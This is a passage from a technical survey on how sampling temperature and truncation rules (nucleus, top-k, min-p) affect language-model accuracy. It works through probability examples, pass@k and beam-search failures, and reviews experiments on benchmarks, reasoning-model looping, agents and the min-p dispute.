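A low temperature makes the most probable tokens more probable, but it doesn't always make the most probable whole answer more probable. Let A again have probability 0.6 and B 0.4, but suppose that A now leads to five equally probable completions and B to only one. Each answer that begins with A has probability 0.12, so the B answer, with 0.4, is the most probable. A low temperature makes the B answer less probable because it favors A over B at the first token.

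At T = 0.5 the decoder squares the probabilities of the two first tokens and rescales them. The probability of A becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, so the probability of the B answer falls from 40% to 31%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the six whole answers instead would raise the B answer to 69%, because the five A answers would have a total weight of 5 × 0.0144 = 0.072, against 0.16 for the B answer.

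Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe token-level temperature and whole-answer sharpening as applying the same two operations in a different order. With α = 1/T, which is 2 here, token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of all the completions of a token, then raises the sum to the power α. Whole-answer sharpening raises each completion's probability to the power α, then adds the results. A token whose probability is split among many completions gets less weight under whole-answer sharpening, because each small probability shrinks separately.

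A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two procedures also rescale differently. Whole-answer sharpening divides every squared probability by the same total, here 0.232. Token-level temperature divides at each step by a number that depends on the text so far. At the first token, this divisor is 0.52 for every answer. At the second, it is 0.2 for an A answer and 1 for the B answer. The procedures agree only if the product of these divisors is the same for every answer.

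Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact size of the gap. To get from the token-level odds of A against B to the whole-answer odds, multiply by

exp((1 − α)(H(A) − H(B))),

where H is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the possible completions. For n equally probable completions it is log n. In the example the factor is 1/5, which takes the odds from 2.25 to 0.45.

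*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, uses a similar construction to prove that the gap between token-level temperature and whole-answer sharpening can be almost total. Suppose B is ten times as probable as A, but B has 10,000 equally probable completions and A has one. At T = 0.5, token-level temperature gives A about 1% of the probability, and whole-answer sharpening gives it about 99%.

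Lowering the token-level temperature can favour answers that share a first word. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns probability 0.3 each to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and 0.1 to irrelevant answers. Two of the actions begin with "tap", so "tap" has probability 0.6 as the first word. As the token-level temperature falls towards 0, so does the probability of "close door", although it was originally as likely as each of the other two actions. If the temperature is applied to whole answers instead, the probability of each action approaches one third.

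Which procedure works better depends on the question. If the B answer in the first example is correct, whole-answer sharpening raises the success rate from 40% to 69%. If the five A answers are instead different wordings of the correct answer, it lowers the success rate from 60% to 31%. Ordinary decoders use the token-level version because whole-answer sharpening requires a sum over every possible completion. Some newer samplers approximate the whole-answer version with extra computation.

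Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the token-level temperature always spreads out the probabilities for a single next token, but they construct a two-token model in which it makes whole outputs less varied. We can measure variety by entropy, which for equally probable answers is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one. Raising T from 0.5 to 2 also lowers the entropy of the six answers above, from 2.50 to 2.27 bits, because the decoder picks A less often and only A leads to a choice of completions.

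### The best temperature depends on the number of tries

A test with two problems shows why the best temperature for pass@1 can differ from the best for pass@100.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.496 | 0.55 |
| High temperature | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.504 | 0.997 |

The low temperature gives a higher success rate when the model has one try, but the high temperature does better with as few as two. With 100 tries, the model almost certainly solves the easy problem at either temperature, but its chance of solving the hard problem is 10% at the low temperature and more than 99% at the high temperature.

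For a single problem, 1 − (1 − s)^k rises whenever s rises, so the temperature with the highest s is best for every k. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) uses this observation, which it credits to Slocum and colleagues, to show that the best temperature doesn't change with k simply because more tries reward variety. In the table, the low temperature is always better for the easy problem and the high temperature is always better for the hard one. The best overall setting changes only because k changes how much each problem counts. Chen and colleagues found that a code model needed a higher temperature for pass@100 than for pass@1. If its tries were independent, the problems it was tested on must have responded differently to temperature.

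Each problem's weight is the slope of 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is k(1 − s)^(k−1). For k = 100, the slope is about 91 at s = 0.001 and practically zero at s = 0.7. Raising s from 0.001 to 0.002 on the hard problem adds almost nine percentage points to the chance of solving it in 100 tries, while raising s from 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy problem adds practically nothing.

The best temperature doesn't have to rise with k. Jeong proves that it cannot fall as k increases if each pass@k curve has a single peak and a higher temperature always helps problems with lower success rates proportionally more, or harms them proportionally less. He also gives an example where it falls. Let t be a temperature between 0 and 1. A fifth of the problems have a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6t, and the rest have a rate of 0.2 + 0.6t. For one try, the best temperature is 1, because a higher temperature helps most of the problems.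 But the minority then has a success rate of only 0.1, and with more tries those problems account for a larger share of the remaining failures. The best temperature drops to 0.72 for three tries and approaches 0.42, where both groups have the same success rate, as the number of tries grows.

Mixing temperatures may work better than choosing one. In the two-problem test, one try at each temperature gives a pass@2 of 0.510, higher than two tries at either. Orly and colleagues found that the best mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature in their data, but that adjusting a single temperature for each value of k recovered much of the difference.

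### Small errors compound

In a long answer, a small change in the probability that each token is acceptable can greatly change the success rate. If that probability is 0.9999 and one bad token ruins the answer, a 2,000-token answer succeeds with probability 0.9999^2,000, or about 0.82. With a per-token probability of 0.999, the success rate falls to about 0.14.

A modest change in temperature can greatly change the success rate. Suppose a task requires 2,000 correct tokens in a row, and the only alternative at each step is one bad token with probability 0.001 at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.75 cuts that probability to about 0.0001, which raises the success rate from 0.14 to 0.82.

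The number of bad tokens also matters. If a single bad token has probability 0.001 at T = 1, its probability rises to about 0.03 at T = 2. If 1,000 bad tokens share that 0.001 equally, their total probability at T = 2 is about 0.5, so the decoder picks a bad token about half the time. Truncation can prevent this by removing the bad tokens.

The calculation assumes that errors are never repaired and that every token is critical, and neither assumption is safe for a model that checks its work. If the model corrects nine errors in ten, an error rate of 0.001 has the same effect as an uncorrected rate of 0.0001, and the success rate is again 0.82. If only 100 of the 2,000 tokens could ruin the answer, the success rate would be 0.90 even without corrections. The calculation therefore gives the worst case for a given error rate, and it suits tasks where every token matters, such as copying a password,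 better than tasks like writing an essay.

Low temperatures help with long answers because token errors compound, but greedy decoding can commit the model to a wrong first step. Many answers face both risks. In the next table, the model must first choose option B (probability 0.4) over option A (0.6), and then write 2,000 tokens without an error. Each of these tokens has one wrong alternative and is right with probability 0.999 at T = 1.

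| Temperature | Chooses B | Makes no later error | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Orly and colleagues found this single-peaked curve for many questions. They also describe a common variant in which greedy decoding fails but success peaks just above T = 0. This happens when A and B have nearly equal probabilities. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the decoder already picks B 40% of the time at T = 0.1. Failure under greedy decoding is then a poor sign of difficulty, because a little randomness is enough for the model to succeed.

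### Possible and impossible answers

At any temperature above zero, every answer remains possible unless truncation reduces its probability to zero. Suppose a solution depends on one token with probability 0.04, the top token at that position has probability 0.6, and the rest of the solution is guaranteed to follow. Without truncation, the model has a 0.98 probability of finding the solution at least once in 100 tries. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes every token with probability below 0.06, so the model can't find the solution however many times it tries. With a fraction of 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.03 and the solution is possible again.

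The order of temperature scaling and truncation also matters. If the decoder applies T = 2 before min-p, the needed token's probability rises to about a quarter of the top token's, so it survives. No temperature can restore the token if the decoder truncates first. The model may still reach the same solution with different wording, since truncation blocks only particular token sequences.

This makes it hard to say what a language model "can" do. A positive probability of success is not enough when sampling without truncation, as the case of UNIFORM showed. With truncation, whether the probability is positive at all may depend on a cut-off of 0.05 or 0.1 that someone chose for other reasons. A claim that a model can do a task is more useful if it states a number of tries. At a success rate of one in a trillion, a system that produced 1,000 answers a second would need about 32 years on average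 to get one right.

In practice, rounding can make a rare token impossible to sample. A program that stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers rounds exp(−104) to zero. At T = 0.1, any token whose logit is 10.4 below the top one therefore gets a probability of zero, although at T = 1 it would appear about once for every 33,000 appearances of the top token.

Repeated failure cannot show that an answer is impossible. Wu and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 1,024 to 13,312 at T = 0.7 on the 2025 AIME. Some previously unsolved problems then got a correct final answer, but GPT-5, used to check the reasoning, classified these answers as guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right about 13 times in 13,312 samples. If none of those samples contains a valid solution, we can be 95% confident only that the model's chance of producing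 one is below about 1 in 4,400 per sample. To learn whether the decoder has ruled out a known solution, an evaluator would have to check the probabilities of its tokens against the truncation rule.

### When the most probable translation was empty

Before chatbots, machine translation researchers asked whether bad output came from a model or from its decoder. They usually tried to find the most probable translation, called the mode. Since they could not check every possible sentence, they used beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the most probable translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one.

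*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) eliminates search errors with a method that is certain to find the mode, though it is too slow for everyday use. The method starts with the translation found by beam search, then drops any partial translation whose probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This never discards the mode, because every added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Stahlberg and Byrne tested the method on 2,169 sentences translated from English to German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

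| Decoder | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. With a larger and better model, this was still true of 25.8% of sentences. Multiplying word probabilities shows how this can happen. If a model gives each of 20 words in a good translation a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00004. An empty translation needs only the end marker, so it is more probable if the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start. The most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences above 40 tokens.

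Stahlberg and Byrne found a serious model error that search errors had been hiding. When they forbade translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, the results were still often far too short. Whole-answer sharpening, pushed to its limit, always returns the mode, so with this model it would have produced an empty translation for half the sentences, whereas greedy decoding, the zero-temperature limit of token-level sampling, never produced one.

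Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem of bad translations to searching for the mode, the single most probable output. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text like the training data, the empty translation appeared in the samples for only 7% to 29% of sentences, depending on the languages, and for those sentences it appeared about once in 1,000 samples. An output this rare can still be the mode, because the rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of other translations. The samples also matched human translations in length and word choice better than beam search outputs did. Eikema and Aziz concluded that a model should be judged by its whole distribution rather than its mode. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on language models, accepts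 this conclusion but examines what causes bad modes and whether searching for probable outputs can still be useful.

A single random sample from the model's distribution scored worse on average than the result of beam search. Eikema and Aziz got better translations by drawing 30 samples and choosing the one most similar to the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. This method avoids the empty translation, which resembles none of the other samples. On average it beat beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data was scarce, but did worse for German.

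## Experiments that vary temperature and sampling and score single answers

The decoder's effect depends on the probabilities that real models give to their tokens, so only experiments can show how large it is. The simplest experiments keep the weights and questions fixed, vary the temperature or truncation rule, and score each answer separately, which gives a pass@1 for each setting. The results range from no measurable effect to the loss of almost every correct answer.

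### Multiple-choice questions

Many later studies start from a null result in Renze and Guven (2024), *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. Renze and Guven tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 2, on 100 multiple-choice questions from ten existing tests in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. One of the nine, GPT-3.5, was also tested on the same questions with four other prompting techniques, and on a longer exam of 1,000 questions.

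Accuracy hardly changed up to T = 1. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the scores from all temperatures together and checks whether some temperatures get higher ranks than others. Its p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if temperature had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For GPT-3.5 on the long exam, p was 0.40. The lowest p-value among the nine models was 0.07, for the smaller Llama 2, which did no better than guessing. Above T = 1, they tested only GPT-3.5. Its accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about T = 1.6, where the text was incoherent.

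The Kruskal-Wallis test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models answered the same questions at every temperature, but the test assumes a separate set for each, so differences between easy and hard questions count as noise. With separate sets and no effect of temperature, the test statistic would average 10. It was below 4 for seven of the nine models, which suggests that reusing the questions made the test too conservative. Models got most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With two separate sets of 100 such questions, a standard test could only detect a difference of about 12 points or more. The Kruskal-Wallis test also doesn't take the order of the temperatures into account, so it is poor at detecting the gradual decline that Renze and Guven saw in most of the models.

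Renze and Guven also split the long exam by subject, and two of the ten parts showed significant differences between temperatures: logic puzzles from a law school admission test (p below 0.001) and school mathematics (p = 0.019). In a follow-up test, both differences came from the contrast between the all-or-nothing results at T = 0 and the more varied ones at higher temperatures. Accuracy on individual problems changed, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The null result therefore applies to the average score and leaves open whether the model gets a given question right.

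The answer format also matters. With the plainest prompt, GPT-3.5 returned only the letter of its answer, so it had no chain of reasoning that a badly sampled token could disrupt. Short choices seem just as stable in newer models. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in which models choose between two options, found no significant difference between T = 0 and the vendors' recommended temperatures in any of eleven models.

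### Greedy decoding against averaged samples

Longer answers give a different result. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 without truncation. They drew between 16 and 128 answers to each question, depending on the test, and averaged the scores. The table shows the greedy score followed by the sampled average for some of their models. MMLU-Redux contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K contains school word problems, and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks. In AlpacaEval 2, another model judges answers to open-ended requests.

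| Model | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 / 82.4 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8 / 50.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4 / 61.7 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.1 / 49.6 | 74.5 / 73.1 | 48.2 / 35.7 | 17.5 / 18.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 / 48.4 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 | 15.4 / 13.0 |

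Greedy decoding beats sampling on almost every benchmark except AlpacaEval, and its lead is largest in programming, where one wrong token can break a program. Sampling cuts Llama-3-8B's HumanEval score by nearly half. On AlpacaEval, sampling scores higher for six of the seven models, but for most of them the lead is no larger than the typical variation between sampled runs. Only Llama-3-8B gains clearly more than that.

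The choice of decoding method can also change which model scores higher. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B leads Yi-1.5-6B by nine points under greedy decoding and trails it by one under sampling.

A model's score on a single sampled run can be far from its average. The best and worst of Qwen2-7B's 128 runs through HumanEval were 27 points apart, so the best run was probably about 14 points above the average. Choosing the best answer to each question, rather than the best whole run, raises scores much more. Song and colleagues report that models of about 7 billion parameters can then outperform GPT-4-Turbo.

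They illustrate the strength of greedy decoding with a problem about someone who has paid 60 dollars for ten karate classes. The problem asks how many classes he can miss before each one he attends costs more than 10 dollars. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B correctly answers 4, while 89% of its sampled answers are wrong. But the greedy answer divides 60 by 10 to get a price of 6 dollars per class, then subtracts those 6 dollars from the 10 classes, which gives the right number by coincidence. The answer is scored as a success, but it is little evidence that Qwen2-7B can solve the problem.

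### Six abilities and three sizes of model

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) examined whether the effect of temperature differs between kinds of task. They tested twelve open models in three size groups (1–4, 6–13 and 40–80 billion parameters). Each model answered every question three times at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. They measured the link between temperature and score with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if every rise in temperature lowers the score and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

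| Ability | Spearman correlation with temperature |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | −0.07 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | −0.09 |
| Creative writing | −0.10 |
| Following instructions | −0.37 |
| Translation | −0.40 |
| Summarising | −0.45 |

A correlation near zero does not always mean temperature is harmless. Creative writing by the medium and large models improved up to about T = 1.3 and then got worse, and such a rise and fall can produce a correlation near zero. On causal reasoning, the small models scored only about seven points above chance at most temperatures, so their scores had little room to fall.

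The fall was often sudden. Ability to follow instructions hardly changed up to T = 1, then dropped between 1.0 and 1.3 in small models, between 1.3 and 1.6 in medium ones and between 1.6 and 1.9 in large ones. Li and colleagues call the point of the drop the "mutation temperature". Nucleus sampling probably delayed it. The models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits each. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models with 16-bit weights, the scores changed but the best temperatures stayed much the same. GPT-3.5 graded three of the six abilities, and nobody checked its grades case by case.

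They also built a program that predicts which ability a prompt needs and sets the temperature to suit it. On three tasks from SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, this nearly doubled the average score of the smallest model they tried, from 25% to 49%. It added one point for an 8-billion-parameter model and nothing for a large one. Most of the small model's gain came from a task in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The score on that task rose from 20% to 50%, which is what random guessing between yes and no would score. A better temperature seems to have got the model to give usable answers, but the result doesn't show that it could tell the meanings apart.

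### What happens when accuracy collapses

A lower score at a high temperature could mean that the model reaches wrong conclusions or that it never finishes an answer. La Rosa distinguished these cases by recording the outcome of each answer. He ran 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at T = 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, using the same prompts and grading throughout. At each temperature, each model answered 50 GSM8K questions and 50 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions three times each. He calculated 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions.

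When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of 13 models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48% to 10% (confidence interval for the loss: 28 to 48 points), and Qwen3-4B did not fall. In the six models with the largest losses, the share of answers that hit the length limit or contained no usable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the share of finished but wrong answers did not rise. One response to an accounting question began sensibly with the gross profit method and ended in strings of unrelated words such as "sediment conduit France called coaching".

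Llama-3.1-8B finished only 19 of its 150 MMLU-Pro answers in the requested form at T = 1.3. Of these, 79% were correct, the same share that greedy decoding got right on the same questions. The two shares were also equal for OLMo-3-7B and within two points of each other for Qwen3.5-9B. For these three models, the high temperature kept most answers from being finished in the requested form but did not make the finished ones worse. Finished answers from Hermes-3-8B, however, were 16 points less accurate than greedy decoding on the same questions, and those from Mistral-7B were 21 points less accurate. The finished answers may also be an unrepresentative group, such as those with the shortest reasoning.

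Models that stayed accurate at T = 1.3 collapsed at higher temperatures. Gemma-3-12B lost 3 points on GSM8K at T = 1.3, 15 at 1.5 and 84 at 2.0. Within the usual range of defaults, from 0.6 to 1.0, La Rosa counts Llama-3.1-8B as the only one of the 13 models that did not maintain its accuracy.

### Reasoning models

Most current models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a low temperature can make some of them get stuck repeating the same text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models problems from the AIME and collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. At the low end of the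 temperature range, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers and one with 32 billion in 37%.

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning. Their evidence comes from models trained to imitate the output of a larger "teacher" model. A perfect imitation would loop no more than its teacher, but with greedy decoding (T = 0), OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on hard problems (51% of greedy answers) than on easy ones (13%).

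A model trained to imitate a teacher can learn to loop under greedy decoding. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate something with probability 0.3. The student can restate, but cannot tell which of five possible steps is right, so it fits the teacher's text best by giving each step a probability of 0.14. Restating, still at 0.3, is now the most probable action, so greedy decoding restates, reaches a similar point and restates again. Sampling at T = 1 moves on 70% of the time, though usually with the wrong step. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this kind of loop by training small models from scratch to find paths through a simple graph.

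Raising the temperature helps the model escape the loop but does not teach it the right step. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped, but their answers were still much longer than their teacher's.

Accuracy can rise when fewer answers loop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested versions of Qwen3 with weights compressed to 2 bits each. Going from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised the 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, cut the share of answers with loops from 29% to 18%, and shortened the average answer by more than a quarter. Compression had damaged the 8-billion-parameter version too badly for either setting to help. Its accuracy stayed at 16% to 17%, and almost all its answers looped or ran out of space.

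Several studies suggest that reasoning changes how a model responds to temperature, though some of the evidence is thin. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. When the others answered without reasoning, they got worse as the temperature rose, but one of them, gpt-oss:20b, got better with temperature when it was allowed more reasoning.

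In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They used two prompts, with reasoning on and off, and collected one answer per problem in each setting. They report that reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6 at T = 0 and by 14.3 at T = 1. But Grok's accuracy with reasoning was about the same at every temperature tested, with 42 of 78 answers correct at T = 0 and 43 at T = 1. The ratio grew because the number of correct answers without reasoning fell from 7 to 3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

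Very high temperatures can still hurt a model that reasons. In La Rosa's test of Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 56% at T = 0.7 to 46% at T = 1.3, compared with a drop of only about 3 points without reasoning. The test with reasoning on covered just 25 questions, and the confidence interval for the 10-point drop runs from 2 to 20 points. A long chain of reasoning may therefore have more chances to loop at low temperatures and more chances to break down at high ones.

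There may be a wide range in between where little changes. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a study of mental imagery, found no significant difference between T = 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tried eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that both temperature and top-p could shift scores substantially, especially on small tests such as a year's AIME, where each of the 30 problems is worth more than three percentage points.

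### Agents

An agent is a model that acts through software, such as by running commands. A task may take dozens of steps, and each command changes what the model sees next. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two unnamed open models, E and F, as agents on 79 hacking puzzles from Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The agents attempted every puzzle ten times at each of five temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. The institutes analysed the results with a Bayesian model that accounts for differences in task difficulty.

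Model E's success rate fell significantly as the temperature rose, but model F's did not change. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the number of distinct tool calls that E made on Intercode rose by about 142%, while its average score fell by about 39%. Some of the new calls may have been garbled, because a count of distinct calls includes those that differ only by a typing error.

Seah and colleagues suggest that truncation protected model F. F ran with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64, while E had no truncation. Their explanation fits La Rosa's findings. But E and F are different models, and nobody ran E with F's truncation settings, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of the sampler from that of the weights.

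*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), another study of similar puzzles, found that models solved more puzzles when temperature and top-p were both high, at about 1.0. This was particularly true of strong models such as Claude. GPT-4.1 did best at T = 0.6, solving 21 puzzles, but its score varied little. *OPT-BENCH* (2025), which has agents improve machine-learning programs over repeated attempts, also found that the best temperature differed between models, with GPT-4o doing best at T = 0.

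Averages can hide large changes here too. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) tested three models on working out hidden rules by experimenting, in six kinds of task at two levels of difficulty. It concludes that temperature made only a slight difference. DeepSeek-V3's average scores over the twelve categories at T = 0 and T = 1 differ by only 0.3 points, but its scores differ by 27 points in one category and by 13.5 points in the opposite direction in another. These swings may be due to chance or real effects that cancel out in the average.

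Recent commercial models often score about the same at different temperatures. On *PhysAI-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions about drones, Grok 4.5 averaged 64.4% at T = 0.2 and T = 0.5 and 63.2% at T = 0.8. Claude Fable 5's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.16 points across four temperatures from 0 to 0.8. Such small differences could mean that the model strongly favours the same decisions at every temperature, or that the service ignores the setting, since some vendors fix the temperature of their reasoning models.

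### Truncation and the min-p dispute

Long before reasoning models, Holtzman and colleagues found that low temperatures and beam search made models such as GPT-2 produce generic, repetitive text. They proposed nucleus sampling to fix both this repetition and the unreliable tail of low-probability tokens. Li and colleagues report that it came closest to human writing in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. This is good evidence for using it to write stories or articles, but resemblance to human writing doesn't show that an answer is correct.

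La Rosa tested whether truncation improves correctness. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3 for a fragile model and a robust one, averaged over several levels of numerical precision. Temperature is applied before truncation except where the table shows a different order.

| Decoder | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 16.0% | 62.8% |
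| Nucleus, p = 0.95, before temperature | 37.5% | 61.7% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 26.8% | 61.2% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 39.5% | 62.9% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| Greedy, for comparison | 54.0% | 61.6% |

Truncation recovers most of Llama-3.1-8B's lost performance, but Qwen3-4B had no loss to recover. In 96 comparisons on six robust models at T = 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain from any truncation rule was 3.3 points. With so few questions, a true gain of up to 9 points remains possible.

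Min-p has been more sharply disputed. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and claimed that it gave better and more varied text than other samplers, and higher scores on tests such as GSM8K. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch then re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) and concluded that it did not support these claims.

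One objection is that the samplers were tuned unequally. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, in the part of the original work where another model judged the text, min-p received about twice as many trial settings as nucleus sampling and ten times as many as plain temperature sampling. Extra trials tend to raise a sampler's best score even if the sampler is no better. For example, if ten settings are equally good and random error shifts each measured score by about one point, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, while the score from a single trial will have no such bias.

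To compare samplers fairly, Schaeffer and colleagues ran four of them on GSM8K with a range of small open models. They used 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six cut-offs for each truncation rule. They then drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler, up to 100, and compared the best scores. Min-p's were largely indistinguishable from those of the other samplers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalysed the original ratings by human readers. Nguyen and colleagues had left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. They had also pooled all the conditions into a single test, although they said that min-p scored higher in every setting. Schaeffer and colleagues instead made 12 separate comparisons, of quality and variety at three temperatures against two rival samplers. Min-p was significantly better in five. After a correction for the number of tests,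 it was significantly better only in quality at T = 3, compared with plain sampling.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the min-p authors responded by adding the missing ratings to the published table and withdrawing figures on how many software projects used min-p. They also pointed out that the GSM8K reanalysis had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had copied that format from the min-p authors' own public notebook, and when they repeated the runs with the standard format, min-p did better for 2 of 12 models. The min-p authors also ran a new study with human readers, using longer texts and different settings. Min-p scored higher than other methods in some high-temperature conditions, but lower than it did at lower temperatures.

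The disagreement arises partly because the researchers asked different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues let every sampler use its best temperature, and at a low temperature truncation may have little to correct. Their result shows that min-p doesn't raise the best score a model can reach on GSM8K. Min-p could still greatly help someone who has already chosen a high temperature, and La Rosa finds that it does in models whose accuracy has collapsed.

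### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the range of temperatures they tested. In most sweeps that stop at T = 1, average accuracy changes little, and in those that go higher, it usually falls sharply. Song and colleagues' programming scores are a clear exception, since greedy decoding scored 5 to 27 points higher than sampling at T = 1.

Answer length explains part of the rest. At T = 1.3, about half of Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K answers ran to the length limit. MMLU-Pro answers are nearly twice as long, with a median of 398 tokens against 212 for GSM8K across La Rosa's models at T = 0.7. If the text has the same small chance of breaking down at every token, a 51% failure rate at 212 tokens implies a rate of about 74% at 398. The observed rate was 86%, so length alone accounts for most of the difference between the two tests. At that chance of breakdown,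 about 0.3% per token, a one-letter answer would almost never fail.

The effect of temperature also depends on how many good choices there are for the next token, which are few in a translation or program and many in a story. Song and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.5, Llama-3-8B did poorly on GSM8K and HumanEval but still did fairly well on open-ended requests.

The role of model size is less clear than Li and colleagues' results suggest. Song and colleagues also found smaller losses in larger models of one family, Qwen2, which lost more than half of its GSM8K score under sampling at 0.5 billion parameters and about a seventh at 7 billion. But in La Rosa's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B lost less than one point on MMLU-Pro between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, while Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and larger model, lost 29. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the same size and share pretrained weights, yet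 Hermes lost half as much as Llama. Training must therefore account for some of the differences between size groups.

These differences are more likely to change how two models compare when the models' scores are close. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EVALOOOP*, ranked models by how many times they could turn a program into a description and back without breaking it. Rankings at other temperatures and with other prompts correlated above 0.95 with the original ranking. Even with a correlation that high, models with adjacent ranks can swap places, as Qwen2-7B and Yi-1.5-6B did on GSM8K. Similar average scores can also hide differences in which problems are solved. Wu and colleagues found that, with many samples per problem, models solve different hard problems at different temperatures.

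## Experiments that draw many samples at different temperatures

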